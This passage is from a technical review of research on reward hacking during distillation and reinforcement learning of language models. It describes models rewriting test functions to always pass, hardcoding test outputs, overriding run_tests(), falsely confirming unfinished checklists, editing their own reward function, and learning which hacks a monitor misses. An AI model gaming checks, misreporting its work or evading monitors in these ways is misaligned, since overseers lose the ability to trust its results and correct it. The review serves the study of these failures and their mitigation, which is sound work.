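The offline version depends more on keeping the same teacher in both stages. Wu and colleagues found that the model that supplies the solutions for imitation should also supply the scores. When they kept Qwen3-32B for the first stage but switched to QwQ-32B for the second, ordinary on-policy distillation lost 3.7 points and the offline version lost 6.8, which left the offline student at 63.1%, slightly below its score after imitation. They also prove that a mismatch biases the updates, but the proof assumes the first teacher is the correct target, so the experiment is the stronger evidence. A developer who wants to use a new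 teacher has to regenerate the imitation data.

### What one stored score leaves out

Storing one score per token also discards information about the alternative tokens. In the divisor example, the stored score trains the student to lower the probability of "3" from 0.6 to 0.03, but the loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to the correct "4" or spreads over hundreds of useless tokens. In online training, the student would sometimes generate those other tokens, and the teacher would score them too.

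Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation*, proved that solutions of this kind exist and found signs of them in practice. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to answer questions by searching for information over several turns. The table gives the average score on five benchmarks, measured by F1, which is based on word overlap with the correct answer. DistOPD is their method.

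| Training | MiroThinker as teacher | Qwen3-32B as teacher | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47.8 | 45.2 | not reported |
| Online on-policy distillation | 49.6 | 48.4 | 168 and 146 |
| Lightning OPD | 44.5 | 42.1 | 17 and 14 |
| DistOPD | 50.5 | 49.5 | 17 and 14 |

The student performed worse after Lightning OPD than after imitation alone, with both teachers and on every benchmark. Its predictions became less certain and moved further from the teacher's. The student's and teacher's predictions had also differed more at the start than they did in mathematics. With Qwen3-32B, 27% of the student's tokens had a reward below −0.4, compared with 13% in mathematics, so more of the training went into making tokens less likely without specifying which tokens should become more likely.

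DistOPD uses the same stored solutions but keeps probabilities for several likely tokens at selected positions and groups the remaining tokens together. The student learns to match a mixture of the teacher's probabilities and its own original ones. DistOPD did well on equally old text, which suggests that Lightning OPD failed mainly because it stored too little about each position. But the mixture also keeps the student closer to its starting point, and DistOPD uses forward KL instead of reverse KL, so either change could account for part of the gain.

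The simpler offline method can work even on long tasks with many turns. He et al. tried an offline version on their programming agents, again with stored scores. When training used only the score of the written token, Qwen3.5-9B did better than with online training on two benchmarks and worse on the third. GLM-4.5-Air stayed within half a point of its online scores on all three. Compute fell from 1,024 to 416 processor-hours for Qwen and from 2,808 to 768 for GLM. GLM-4.5-Air also improved on every benchmark with a DeepSeek model as its teacher, so a student can benefit from offline scores without first imitating the model that supplies them.

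The offline version might also have limited the collapse that Cui and colleagues studied. Before training, about 4% of their student's responses hit the length limit. Online training increased that share with each new batch. In a stored set, it would have stayed at 4%, and developers could have deleted those responses before training. But a teacher's own hacks can be harder to recognise than endless repetition, and the student can learn them too.

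## Experiments on reward hacks carried by a filtered dataset

Developers usually filter a teacher's solutions before a student imitates them, often with the same check that later serves as the reward. Hacks pass that check by definition, so the filter removes ordinary failures and keeps the hacks. Hacks make up a larger share of the filtered data as the problems get harder. Theory doesn't settle whether a share of one or two percent is harmful, or whether a perfect filter would prevent the harm.

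### A puzzle with an editable checker

*Countdown-Code* measures this with an arithmetic game. The player must reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing a few numbers, using each number exactly once. For example, given 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, a solution is 83 − 96/6 − 10.

The model receives the problem as two Python files. The file solution.py holds the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the expression, and test.py holds the function that checks the expression. The model has to return both files, so it can change either one.

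The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test.py accepts the returned solution. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem, which a program can verify exactly with almost no compute. A hack is any attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The main advantage of this design is that the true reward can be verified exactly. In ordinary mathematics training, the two rewards have little room to differ, and in large programming tasks, the true reward takes a lot of work to measure and is partly a matter of judgement.

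The instructions say that the model will get a reward only if the test passes, and they don't forbid changes to the test file. A model that edits the file isn't disobeying an explicit order, though it hasn't solved the puzzle.

OpenAI's o4-mini, the teacher, wrote about 16,000 solutions, each with a summary of its reasoning. The researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the returned tests. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were hacks, which nobody had planted. When o4-mini couldn't find an expression, it occasionally rewrote the checking function, for example so that it always returned True.

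### Imitation followed by reinforcement learning

The researchers first used GRPO to train eight Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though they could have exploited the loophole at any point in training.

Then they had models imitate the 15,599 solutions before running the same reinforcement learning. Hacking started near zero in every model. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not hacked before, it rose to between 80% and 90% of attempts during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Their true reward fell as hacking rose, so hacks were replacing correct solutions, not only attempts that would have failed.

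Imitation probably matters so much because it makes the hack common enough to appear in the solutions sampled during reinforcement learning. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem, or about 160,000 over the run, and a very rare hack might never appear among them. If a model hacks 1.2% of the time, the rate in its training data, about 9% of the groups of eight contain a hack from the first update on. The hack also works on every problem. Under Li and colleagues' rough rule, a hack spreads if the fraction of problems where it works exceeds the current pass rate, so this one can spread at any pass rate below 100%.

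Llama-3.1-8B almost never hacked, even after imitating the same data, and the hack rates of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. The researchers suggest that pretraining and model size both affect how susceptible a model is. The effect of size is hard to judge from these runs because they trained all the weights of the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models but used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, for the larger ones.

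EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also reports large differences between models. After fine-tuning on examples of exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the exploits in a test set of 13 new kinds when the prompt asked them to look. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen fewer than 5%. The two models had learned how to hack about equally well, but GPT-OSS did it more readily without being asked.

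### Contamination at a fixed dataset size

A model might fail to learn reward hacking because its training data contained too few hacks, or because hacks made up too small a share of the data. To separate dataset size from share, the researchers built sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, replacing honest solutions with hacks and keeping the amount of training the same. They then ran reinforcement learning on three 3-billion-parameter models.

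| Model | Hack rate with 5% hacks | With 10% or 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | 45% to 52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | 45% to 52% |

Hacking started later with 5% than with the higher shares in all three models. For Llama, that was the only lasting difference.

These sets differ in the number of hacks as well as the share, since 5% of 2,000 solutions is 100 hacks and 20% is 400. In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate stayed below 20% after it imitated about 190 hacks among 15,599 solutions, but the rate reached about 80% after it imitated only 100 hacks among 2,000. *Countdown-Code* contrasts its results with earlier work on data poisoning, where a fixed number of bad examples was enough regardless of dataset size.

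The honest solutions in the imitation data may affect hacking as much as the hacks do. Nearly eight times as much data gives a model much more practice at the puzzle, and a model that solves more problems honestly gains less from cheating. Results for Qwen2.5-3B also suggest this. Its instruction-tuned version hacked about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning without imitation, compared with about 19% here after imitating data that was 95% honest. The two runs may differ in other ways, but it would be wrong to treat imitation of slightly contaminated data as purely harmful.

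*Right in the Right Way* used a similar Qwen model with 15,000 examples, 10% of them hacks, and got a hack rate above 96% after reinforcement learning. That is about twice the rate in the fixed-size test with the same share of hacks, so the exact percentages depend on the training setup. The paper's prompt told the model to return test.py unchanged, so unclear instructions can't fully explain the hacking.

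A KL penalty towards the imitating model didn't help at either strength tried. This makes sense because the penalty is small compared with the reward for hacking. If the reference model hacks in 10% of its solutions, a model that always hacks, in the same way as the reference, is only ln 10, or 2.3 nats, away from it. At the stronger setting, 0.01, the penalty subtracts 0.023 units of reward, while a reliable hack earns up to a full unit.

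### The form of the hack and its transfer

The imitated hacks also seem to have influenced how the models cheated. On the puzzle with the target of 57, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained by reinforcement learning alone, failed to find a solution. Instead, it computed 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175. It changed the target in all its hacks and never edited the test file. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on o4-mini's solutions before reinforcement learning, left the expression empty and replaced the checking function with one that always returns True. Nearly all its hacks took this form, which o4-mini had also used.

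The larger model hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most probable token and 85.0% when it sampled at random, while the smaller model stayed at about 60% either way. However, the comparison involves two different models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't hack under reinforcement learning alone, so it's unknown what form its hacks would have taken. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B would have been a better test because it learned to hack without imitation, but the analysis of hack types doesn't include it.

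The researchers next gave three of the trained models ordinary programming tasks from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and LeetCodeDataset, a harder set. They showed each model up to three of the tests and hid the rest. A monitor, GPT-5-nano, read every solution that passed the visible tests and flagged those that copied values from the tests or returned constants chosen to pass them. Failing the hidden tests was not enough to count as a reward hack, since a genuine attempt can have a bug.

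| Model | HumanEval, earlier stage | HumanEval, after reinforcement learning | LeetCodeDataset, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% (original model) | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% (original model) | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% (after imitation) | 17% | 10% |

The hack changed with the task. When asked for a function that sums squares, Qwen3-8B wrote one that returned 6 for the list 1, 2, 3 and 14 for the list 1, 4, 9, as the visible tests required, and 0 for everything else. The Countdown training had not included this trick. *Countdown-Code* concludes that the models learned a general disposition to exploit the reward rather than one technique.

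That conclusion is plausible, but the percentages may overstate the change. They are shares of passing solutions, so they can rise because the model writes fewer honest ones, and training on thousands of arithmetic puzzles could well make it worse at programming. The monitor's labels also agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels. Better evidence comes from subtracting reward for hacks during the Countdown training. As the researchers increased this penalty, Qwen2.5-7B's hack rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset, which suggests that the rewarded hacks caused much of the rise.

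### Clean data and later remedies

The most informative control repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after every hack, about one solution in eighty, had been removed from the imitation data. Hacking stayed near zero for the whole run, and true accuracy reached about 78%, the highest of any version tested. The reward was still flawed and the test file was still editable, but removing the hacks from the data was enough to keep this model from exploiting them.

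Removing the hacks required scoring a fixed file of solutions with the true reward only once. Many real tasks have no exact check, so the researchers also tried remedies during reinforcement learning, after the model had imitated the contaminated data.

Adding an instruction not to modify the tests stopped most of the hacking but lowered true accuracy, to near 40% with a mild wording and to zero with a strict one. Anthropic describes *inoculation prompting* as explicitly requesting the undesired behaviour during training and leaving the request out afterwards. With this method, the model hacked in nearly every attempt when the prompt pointed out the loophole and almost never when it didn't. However, true accuracy fell early in training and only partly recovered.

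Penalties worked better, and true accuracy kept improving when a hack received 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 instead of 1. Larger penalties suppressed hacking faster, which may be because GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group average. Suppose a group of 16 attempts contains four honest solutions, eight hacks and four failures. If hacks earn 0.75, the average reward is 0.625, so hacks are above average and training still makes them more likely. If they earn 0.25, the average is 0.375 and training immediately makes them less likely. In Countdown, the penalty needs no answer key because a program can detect tampering by comparing the returned files with the originals, but few real hacks are this easy to detect.

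*Right in the Right Way* trains a second model, a discriminator, to tell the teacher's solutions from the student's, so it doesn't need a definition of the hack. It multiplies the proxy reward by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a solution came from the teacher. With an ideal discriminator, that estimate is the behaviour's frequency among the teacher's solutions divided by the sum of its frequencies in the teacher's and student's solutions. If hacks make up 10% of the teacher's solutions and have risen to 50% of the student's, the reward is multiplied by 0.1/0.6, or 0.17, for a hack and by 0.9/1.4, or 0.64, for an honest solution.

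In the experiment, hacking rose briefly around the thirtieth update and then dropped to about 1%, while true accuracy increased from 20% to 60%. The method tolerates some hacks in the data because it penalises only behaviour that the student shows more often than the teacher. For the same reason, it would offer little protection if most of the teacher's outputs were hacks.

### A dataset with every hack removed

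In the clean-data control, o4-mini wrote its solutions under the same prompt that the student later received. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) tested a harder case, in which the prompt that produced the solutions encouraged hacking and the student never received that prompt.

1. GPT-4o-mini received simple programming problems, each with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, a program had to treat the wrong case specially.
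2. A system prompt urged the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing. Under this prompt, 28% of its solutions were hacks.
3. The model wrote ten solutions to each problem, another model judged which were hacks, and the researchers kept one honest solution at random. They then checked for hacks that the judge had missed and removed them.
4. They deleted the system prompt and trained GPT-4o-mini on what was left, a set of only 146 solutions.
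5. They tested the model on new problems of the same kind.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original, even though it had imitated only honest programs. When the researchers kept the system prompt during training, hacking fell, as expected for a model imitating its own honest solutions. The increase therefore came from removing the prompt, which they call *re-contextualization*.

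The reasoning before each program probably carries the reward hacks. In one example, the model had to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers. It noticed that a test expected the wrong answer, considered adding a special condition to pass that test, and then wrote the correct function. The filter checked only the function, so it kept the solution. But supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token, including those that discuss how to satisfy a faulty test.

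According to a model that classified the reasoning, half of the solutions mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. Of ten solutions sampled at random, the researchers considered two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

Training on honest solutions could increase hacking, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model discusses the tests in 10% of its solutions, hacks in 40% of those and never hacks otherwise, for a hack rate of 4%. Training on the filtered data raises the share of solutions that discuss the tests to 50%. It also teaches the model to end such discussions honestly, so only 20% of those solutions now hack. The overall hack rate rises to 10%. If the model had discussed the tests in 90% of its solutions before training and ended with the same 50% and 20%, its hack rate would have fallen from 36% to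 10%.

This matches what happened when Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before training. In every model, though, deleting the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

The transfer to different models also helps rule out *subliminal learning*, the passing of a trait through data that never mention it, as the only cause of the extra hacking. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the standard example, in which a model told to be obsessed with cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on the numbers starts to favour cats. A trait passed only in this way should not transfer so easily to different models. Subliminal learning may still have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was largest. The 2026 paper attributes subliminal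 learning to LoRA, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether that would apply here.

### Objections to the perfect-labels experiment

Readers of the original post questioned whether the dataset was free of hacks, since a language model had judged it. The researchers replied that 146 solutions are few enough to inspect by hand. They had read many of them, searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test", and found two or three hacks that the judge had missed. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model reasoned and then picked one of two programs, so the label was certain without a judge. This is a good answer, although the post gives fewer details about the multiple-choice version.

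Another reader suspected that the filter had changed the mix of problems. If it mostly removed problems that were easy to hack, the remaining reasoning about tests would come from problems that were nearly impossible to hack, and the model might learn to talk about hacking wherever it could. The researchers answered that they had drawn ten solutions per problem and dropped a problem only if all ten were hacks. Even if the model hacks a problem 90% of the time, ten attempts have about a 65% chance of including at least one honest solution. The change in the mix can therefore explain only a small part of the effect, unless the model hacked some problems almost every time.

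The post also reports that training on honest solutions without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with the prompt. A reader called this comparison misleading, and the criticism seems right. A model trained on hacks that the prompt requests can learn to hack on request, which is weak evidence of how it behaves unasked. The fairer comparison removes the prompt in both cases, and there training on hacks produced more hacking than training on honest solutions, as expected.

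There was also some dispute over whether training and testing used the same kind of data. The problems came from one source, but the training set contained no hacks, while the model's output at test time did. That is a form of distribution shift, and deleting the prompt adds another. The practical warning still holds, because people create these same shifts when they filter a dataset and clean up its prompts.

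Azarbal and colleagues say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why the leading models hack today. They confirmed the effect only on this one kind of programming task. They agreed with readers that training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, would be a valuable test. If the increase disappeared, that would show the reasoning was responsible.

The experiment may still be relevant to solutions found by search, because search pipelines often discard the prompts and hints that helped to produce a solution, as STaR does before training. If a hint gave away the answer, the reasoning left in the training data could still work towards a known result, even where every line is correct. The experiments did not test this possibility, which is inferred from results on one programming task.

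### Several attempts in one context

A search can also help a model discover hacks. The experiments on this start from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024), which trained models on a series of tasks where the possible cheating became steadily more serious. Each task used one round of expert iteration, keeping the attempts that scored above a reward threshold. Some of what the models learned carried over to a final task they had never trained on, where they could edit the code that computed their reward.

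Denison and colleagues had speculated that a model might never discover such behaviour by exploring on its own. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, tested this by letting a model make repeated attempts within one conversation. After each low-scoring attempt, the model received its reward, wrote a reflection on how to do better and tried again with all the earlier text still in its context.

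In one task, a user asks the model to confirm that a checklist is complete before an expensive training run. Some items assigned to the model are unfinished, and only a false confirmation earns the reward. GPT-4o-mini never gamed this task in 10,240 attempts, which puts its true rate below about 0.03%. At least one of ten independent attempts would therefore succeed at most about 0.3% of the time. With reflection, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 2% of conversations, and another model succeeded in up to 97%.

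The hack-share calculation assumed that each attempt at a problem is equally likely to be a hack. That assumption fails with reflection. The model sees from the low reward that its honest attempt didn't work, so its later attempts are more likely to be hacks than its first.

McKee-Reid and colleagues then used both kinds of sampling to produce data for expert iteration with GPT-4o-mini. Both methods had the same budget of generated tokens, and a run stopped if it found fewer than ten examples for a task. The table gives the number of examples found in each of three runs.

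| Task | Single attempts | Up to five attempts with reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a user's philosophical views | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Overrating a user's weak poems | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
| False checklist, with a warning that the user will check | stopped, stopped, 19 | 12, 45, 5 |
| False checklist, without the warning | stopped, stopped, 342 | 78, 144, stopped |

Reflection wasted the budget on extra text in the easy first task, but it helped on harder tasks, where single attempts rarely earned the reward. In two of the three runs with reflection, the model edited its own reward function at least once in the final test. No model trained on single attempts did this.

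The researchers tested the trained models with one attempt and no reflection, so the gaming no longer depended on seeing a low reward first. Their method added the successful attempt to the training set, apparently without the failures and reflections that led to it. If so, the model imitated behaviour that had arisen in response to a low score and learned to produce it unprompted, much as GPT-4o-mini did after Azarbal and colleagues deleted the prompt.

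The evidence that reflection causes reward tampering is weak. Edits to the reward function were very rare, and only one of the single-attempt runs completed the whole series of tasks. That run had 342 examples of the last checklist task, more than either completed run with reflection, and showed no tampering, but one run can't establish much. The experiment better supports a narrower claim, that reflection finds gaming that independent samples miss and adds it to the training data.

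These tasks also exaggerate the danger, because an honest attempt at the checklist tasks could not reach the threshold. The filter therefore selected only hacks, whereas about 1% of the solutions in Countdown-Code were hacks. McKee-Reid and colleagues note that Denison and colleagues got similar results in a version that also rewarded ordinary helpful behaviour.

### Filtering by outcome

An outcome filter can remove only the hacks its check can detect. Keeping solutions that pass the visible tests is useless against hacks, because the purpose of a hack is to pass those tests. In Countdown-Code, where the teacher and the student shared a prompt and few solutions were hacks to begin with, filtering with an exact check of the true outcome removed the problem.

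It is less clear how well an imperfect filter would work. One that caught 90% of the hacks in the Countdown data would leave about 19 among some 15,400 solutions, a smaller share than any of these experiments tested. The fixed-size test suggests that a smaller share delays hacking and may reduce it. But Llama-3.2-3B reached the same high rate of hacking when hacks made up 5% of the data as when they made up 20%, so cutting contamination tenfold wouldn't necessarily cut hacking tenfold.

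Filtering the reasoning as well should help with problems that an outcome check can't detect. Azarbal predicted that halving the share of solutions that mention tests would cut the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. These were guesses made before any experiment, and the lower figure for GPT-4o-mini allows for some subliminal transfer. Such a filter would also remove solutions in which a model notices a faulty test and correctly refuses to satisfy it, which are good examples of the behavior developers want.

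Keeping the original prompt with each solution is simpler, and training GPT-4o-mini this way reduced hacking, whereas training without the original prompt increased it. Developers can do this only if they know the original prompt, which they often don't when they download another group's dataset. Deleting or changing prompts can also reduce hacking if developers generate solutions under a prompt that discourages hacks and train on them without that discouragement.

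Azarbal and colleagues did not follow imitation with reinforcement learning. In Countdown-Code, that second stage raised the hack rate from near zero to above 96%. A dataset with no hacks but plenty of reasoning about tests might therefore seem safe after imitation, yet still make hacks easier for the model to find during reinforcement learning with a flawed reward.

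## Experiments on reward hacks found during online training

A model can also learn a hack that nobody demonstrated. In Countdown-Code, two of eight models learned one through reinforcement learning alone. GPT-4o-mini hacked more after imitating only honest programs.

### A test function the model can overwrite

*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, tests this with Qwen3-4B. With its reasoning mode turned off, the model writes programs for medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. Each prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model's program defines its own run_tests(), that function replaces the real one, a loophole the prompt doesn't mention. A solution counts as a hack if it passes the model's own tests but fails the real ones.

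Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. GRPO used 256 attempts per update, so at that rate the model would hack or try to hack about once every four updates, or only about 20 times in the first 80 to 100 updates. Yet by then, hacks outnumbered correct solutions in every run without an intervention. The hack probably spread from so few examples because GRPO gives rare successes large advantages.

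After 200 updates, the model hacked in 79% of test attempts. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but replaced the test function anyway. The researchers varied the function's name during testing, so the model had learned more than a habit of writing "run_tests". A copy trained without the loophole hacked in about 0% of attempts.

The model may have partly misunderstood the task and thought it was supposed to supply the tests. To check this, the researchers tried a prompt explaining that the function raises an error whenever a test fails, and the hack rate fell to about 21%. They ran this version only once, so the drop could be due to chance, but some of the 79% may reflect an unclear prompt.

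### Penalties and screening

The benchmark compares two uses of a monitor that flags suspected hacks. A *penalty* subtracts reward from flagged attempts, while *screening* leaves them out of the update. Each combination of monitor and method was run three times.

With an exact check as the monitor, the final hack rate was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Models trained with either method also programmed better than models trained without the loophole, which the researchers could not explain. The small rise under screening probably came from attempts that solved the problem but also replaced the tests. The check didn't count these as hacks, so they still received full reward, and training continued to reinforce replacing the tests.

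The researchers also tested two imperfect monitors. The first was a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. It was only 80% accurate during training, but when penalties were based on it, the model didn't learn to hack in any of the three runs. The second was a language model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. It caught about 85% to 95% of hacks but also flagged many honest solutions, so its overall accuracy was about 50%. Penalties based on the judge still limited hacking. Screening was less reliable than penalties, and hacking took over in one of three runs with the probe and two of three with the judge.

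At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties. GRPO applies a penalty to the whole solution, so when the monitor wrongly flags good code, the model becomes less likely to write it, whereas screening only discards the attempt. But heavy screening leaves few attempts in the batch, so any hack the monitor misses has a large influence on the update.

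### Ten runs per setting

Three runs are too few when outcomes vary this much. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used ten runs per setting and trained for 400 updates. They also gave their monitors less information about the loophole, training the probe on other datasets and giving the judge, Qwen3 235B, only a general description of reward hacking.

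With penalties from either monitor, the model still learned to hack in most runs, and its coding ability ended close to where it had started. Simulated monitors that made random errors and had 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A model can learn which hacks a real monitor tends to miss, while random errors have no pattern to exploit. In three runs against the Qwen judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs.

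The probe in the first benchmark probably did better because its training data included hacks from the same environment. Wong and colleagues got similar protection from a probe trained on three earlier runs that had learned to hack. Developers can build such a probe only after finding the hack. In new runs, the model's activations also shifted in a way that lowered the probe's score, even though hacking stayed low.

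Problem difficulty also affected whether and when the model learned to hack. Without a monitor, all ten runs learned to hack on problems that the model initially solved 20% of the time, but only six of ten did on an easier set that it initially solved 49% of the time. Hacking began about 70 updates later on the easier set.

The rewards in this environment can favor hacking even when a fairly accurate monitor penalizes it. A passing solution earns 3.5, including 0.5 for code that compiles, and a failing one earns 0.5. Suppose a monitor is right 90% of the time, with random errors, and subtracts 3 from anything it flags. A hack that passes then earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability $s$ earns $0.2+3s$ on average, because the monitor wrongly penalizes one honest attempt in ten. Hacking therefore earns more on average on any problem that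 the model solves less than 20% of the time. A penalty of 4 would make honest attempts the better choice on every problem, but it would also penalize wrongly flagged honest attempts more heavily.

Wong and colleagues combined easier problems with a more sensitive monitor. They also gave the judge a stronger model and switched the probe from penalties to screening. They tested the combined changes in two other environments. In a medical chat task, where the model gets half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, hacking fell by 22 to 23 points, to the level of training without the loophole. In a task that rewards detailed biographies, where the hack is to invent facts, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9.

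### The majority answer as the reward

In these environments, the researchers built the loophole on purpose. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, studied a reward whose flaw is part of its definition. Their method needs no answer key. The model writes 32 solutions to a mathematics problem, and the most common final answer serves as the correct one:

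$$r(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer in } y \text{ is the most common one}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This works at first because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt is. But it can reinforce a mistake. Suppose six of the 16 attempts at the divisor problem answer 6 and three answer 24. Training then rewards the six wrong solutions and makes the three correct ones less likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under this reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is right.

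Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three sets of problems and tested it on contest problems outside those sets. Peak accuracy was about double the starting level with each training set. On two of the sets, the method matched training with an answer key. On the third, a harder collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it reached 75% of the final performance achieved with an answer key.

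On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while accuracy kept improving in training with the answer key. After 1,200 updates, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1. When all 32 attempts at a problem answer 1, they agree, so each earns full reward. The training reward jumped just as test accuracy fell, so a developer watching only the reward would have mistaken the collapse for a sudden improvement. The KL divergence from the starting model also rose sharply at that point, which could have served as a warning.

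A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority voting in three Qwen models trained on another mathematics set. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 to different science questions after 846 updates. In one case, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but still gave 0 as the answer. The model could evidently still do some of the reasoning but had learned to ignore the result.

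Always answering 1 earns no reward until 1 is the most common answer to some problem. This probably happens first on hard problems. If the 32 attempts at a problem produce almost 32 different answers, two or three that agree by chance are enough to win the vote. An answer that wins on several problems can then spread to others, as the shared wrong answer did in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment.

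Results on easier problems are consistent with this. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, the model did not collapse in three passes through the data, and it was about as accurate as a model trained on the full set with an answer key. They could choose the easy problems by how often the model's answers agreed, so this remedy needs no answer key either. The reward quickly levelled off at around 0.9, which left little to gain from further agreement. They say that longer training might still cause a collapse.

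### Labels from a fixed checkpoint

The majority reward depends on the model's own answers, so it changes as the model trains. Shafayat and colleagues also tested a version with fixed labels. They took the starting model's majority answer to each problem and used it as the label throughout training. The model being trained still wrote new solutions for every update, so the data stayed on-policy.

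Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to that with the changing labels. The paper plots both accuracy curves but gives no scores for this comparison, so the size of any difference is uncertain.

With fixed labels, the model can no longer make an answer count as correct by repeating it, so answering 1 to everything earns a reward only on problems where the stored label happens to be 1. But if the starting model voted for 6 on the divisor problem, the model in training may learn to answer 6 there, and nothing will correct it.

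This result doesn't contradict the common argument for on-policy tree search that a fixed scorer becomes easier to exploit as the model moves away from it. That argument concerns learned scorers, which can overrate unfamiliar text. A stored answer is a single target per problem, and new wording doesn't change whether the final answer matches it. Updating a reward helps when the update adds new information about correctness. Here the updates came only from the model being trained, and they made training less stable without clearly improving accuracy.

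### Recontextualization

Other remedies leave the reward alone and change the data. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, do this by changing the prompt between writing and learning:

1. The model writes solutions under a prompt that discourages the hack, such as "be honest to the user".
2. The usual, flawed reward scores them.
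3. The training program replaces the prompt with a more permissive one, such as "lie to the user", and updates the model as if it had written the solutions under that prompt.
4. The cycle repeats with the updated model.

The model doesn't see the original prompt during the update, so the data are deliberately off-policy, as are STaR's solutions once their hints are deleted. The perfect-labels experiment changed prompts in the opposite direction, which increased hacking.

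Changing the prompt between sampling and training can counteract a flawed reward. Suppose a model hacks in 2% of solutions when the prompt forbids it and in 30% when the prompt allows it, and the reward makes a hack five times as likely to be selected as an honest solution. If the solutions are sampled under the strict prompt, hacks make up about 9% of those selected. Training the model to imitate these under the permissive prompt lowers its hack rate there from 30% towards 9%, even though the reward favours hacks. Without the change of prompt, the same selection would raise the hack rate under the strict prompt from 2% to 9%.

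In the first experiment, GPT-4.1-mini answered requests that mentioned an easily gamed measure of quality, such as the number of keywords. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the best of every 50 answers by that measure. Gaming increased whenever the model generated answers and was trained on them under the same prompt, even if that prompt discouraged gaming. With recontextualization, gaming fell below its starting level. A general instruction to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than one naming the specific trick, so developers may not have to predict exactly how a model will cheat.

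Another experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO to write emails, using a reward based on an unreliable lie detector. In the preference data, undetected lies scored 2, honest emails 1 and detected lies −1. With a detector that caught 70% of lies, recontextualized models had a higher true reward than ordinarily trained ones. They also did better than models trained with a stronger KL penalty, which could prevent deception but also limited how much the models learned. The 2026 conference version adds that the method reduced sycophancy and the overwriting of evaluation functions.

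The researchers then improved the detector to catch 95% of lies, which shows the method's drawbacks when the reward is already good. In the table, the true reward is zero for a deceptive email and otherwise equals the training reward.

| Training | Deceptive emails | Training reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 4.4% | 1.97 | 1.90 |
| Recontextualized GRPO | 6.0% | 1.81 | 1.71 |

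Recontextualization achieved about 80% of the ordinary method's gain in true reward. Developers who don't know how good their reward is may accept this smaller gain in exchange for protection against reward hacking.

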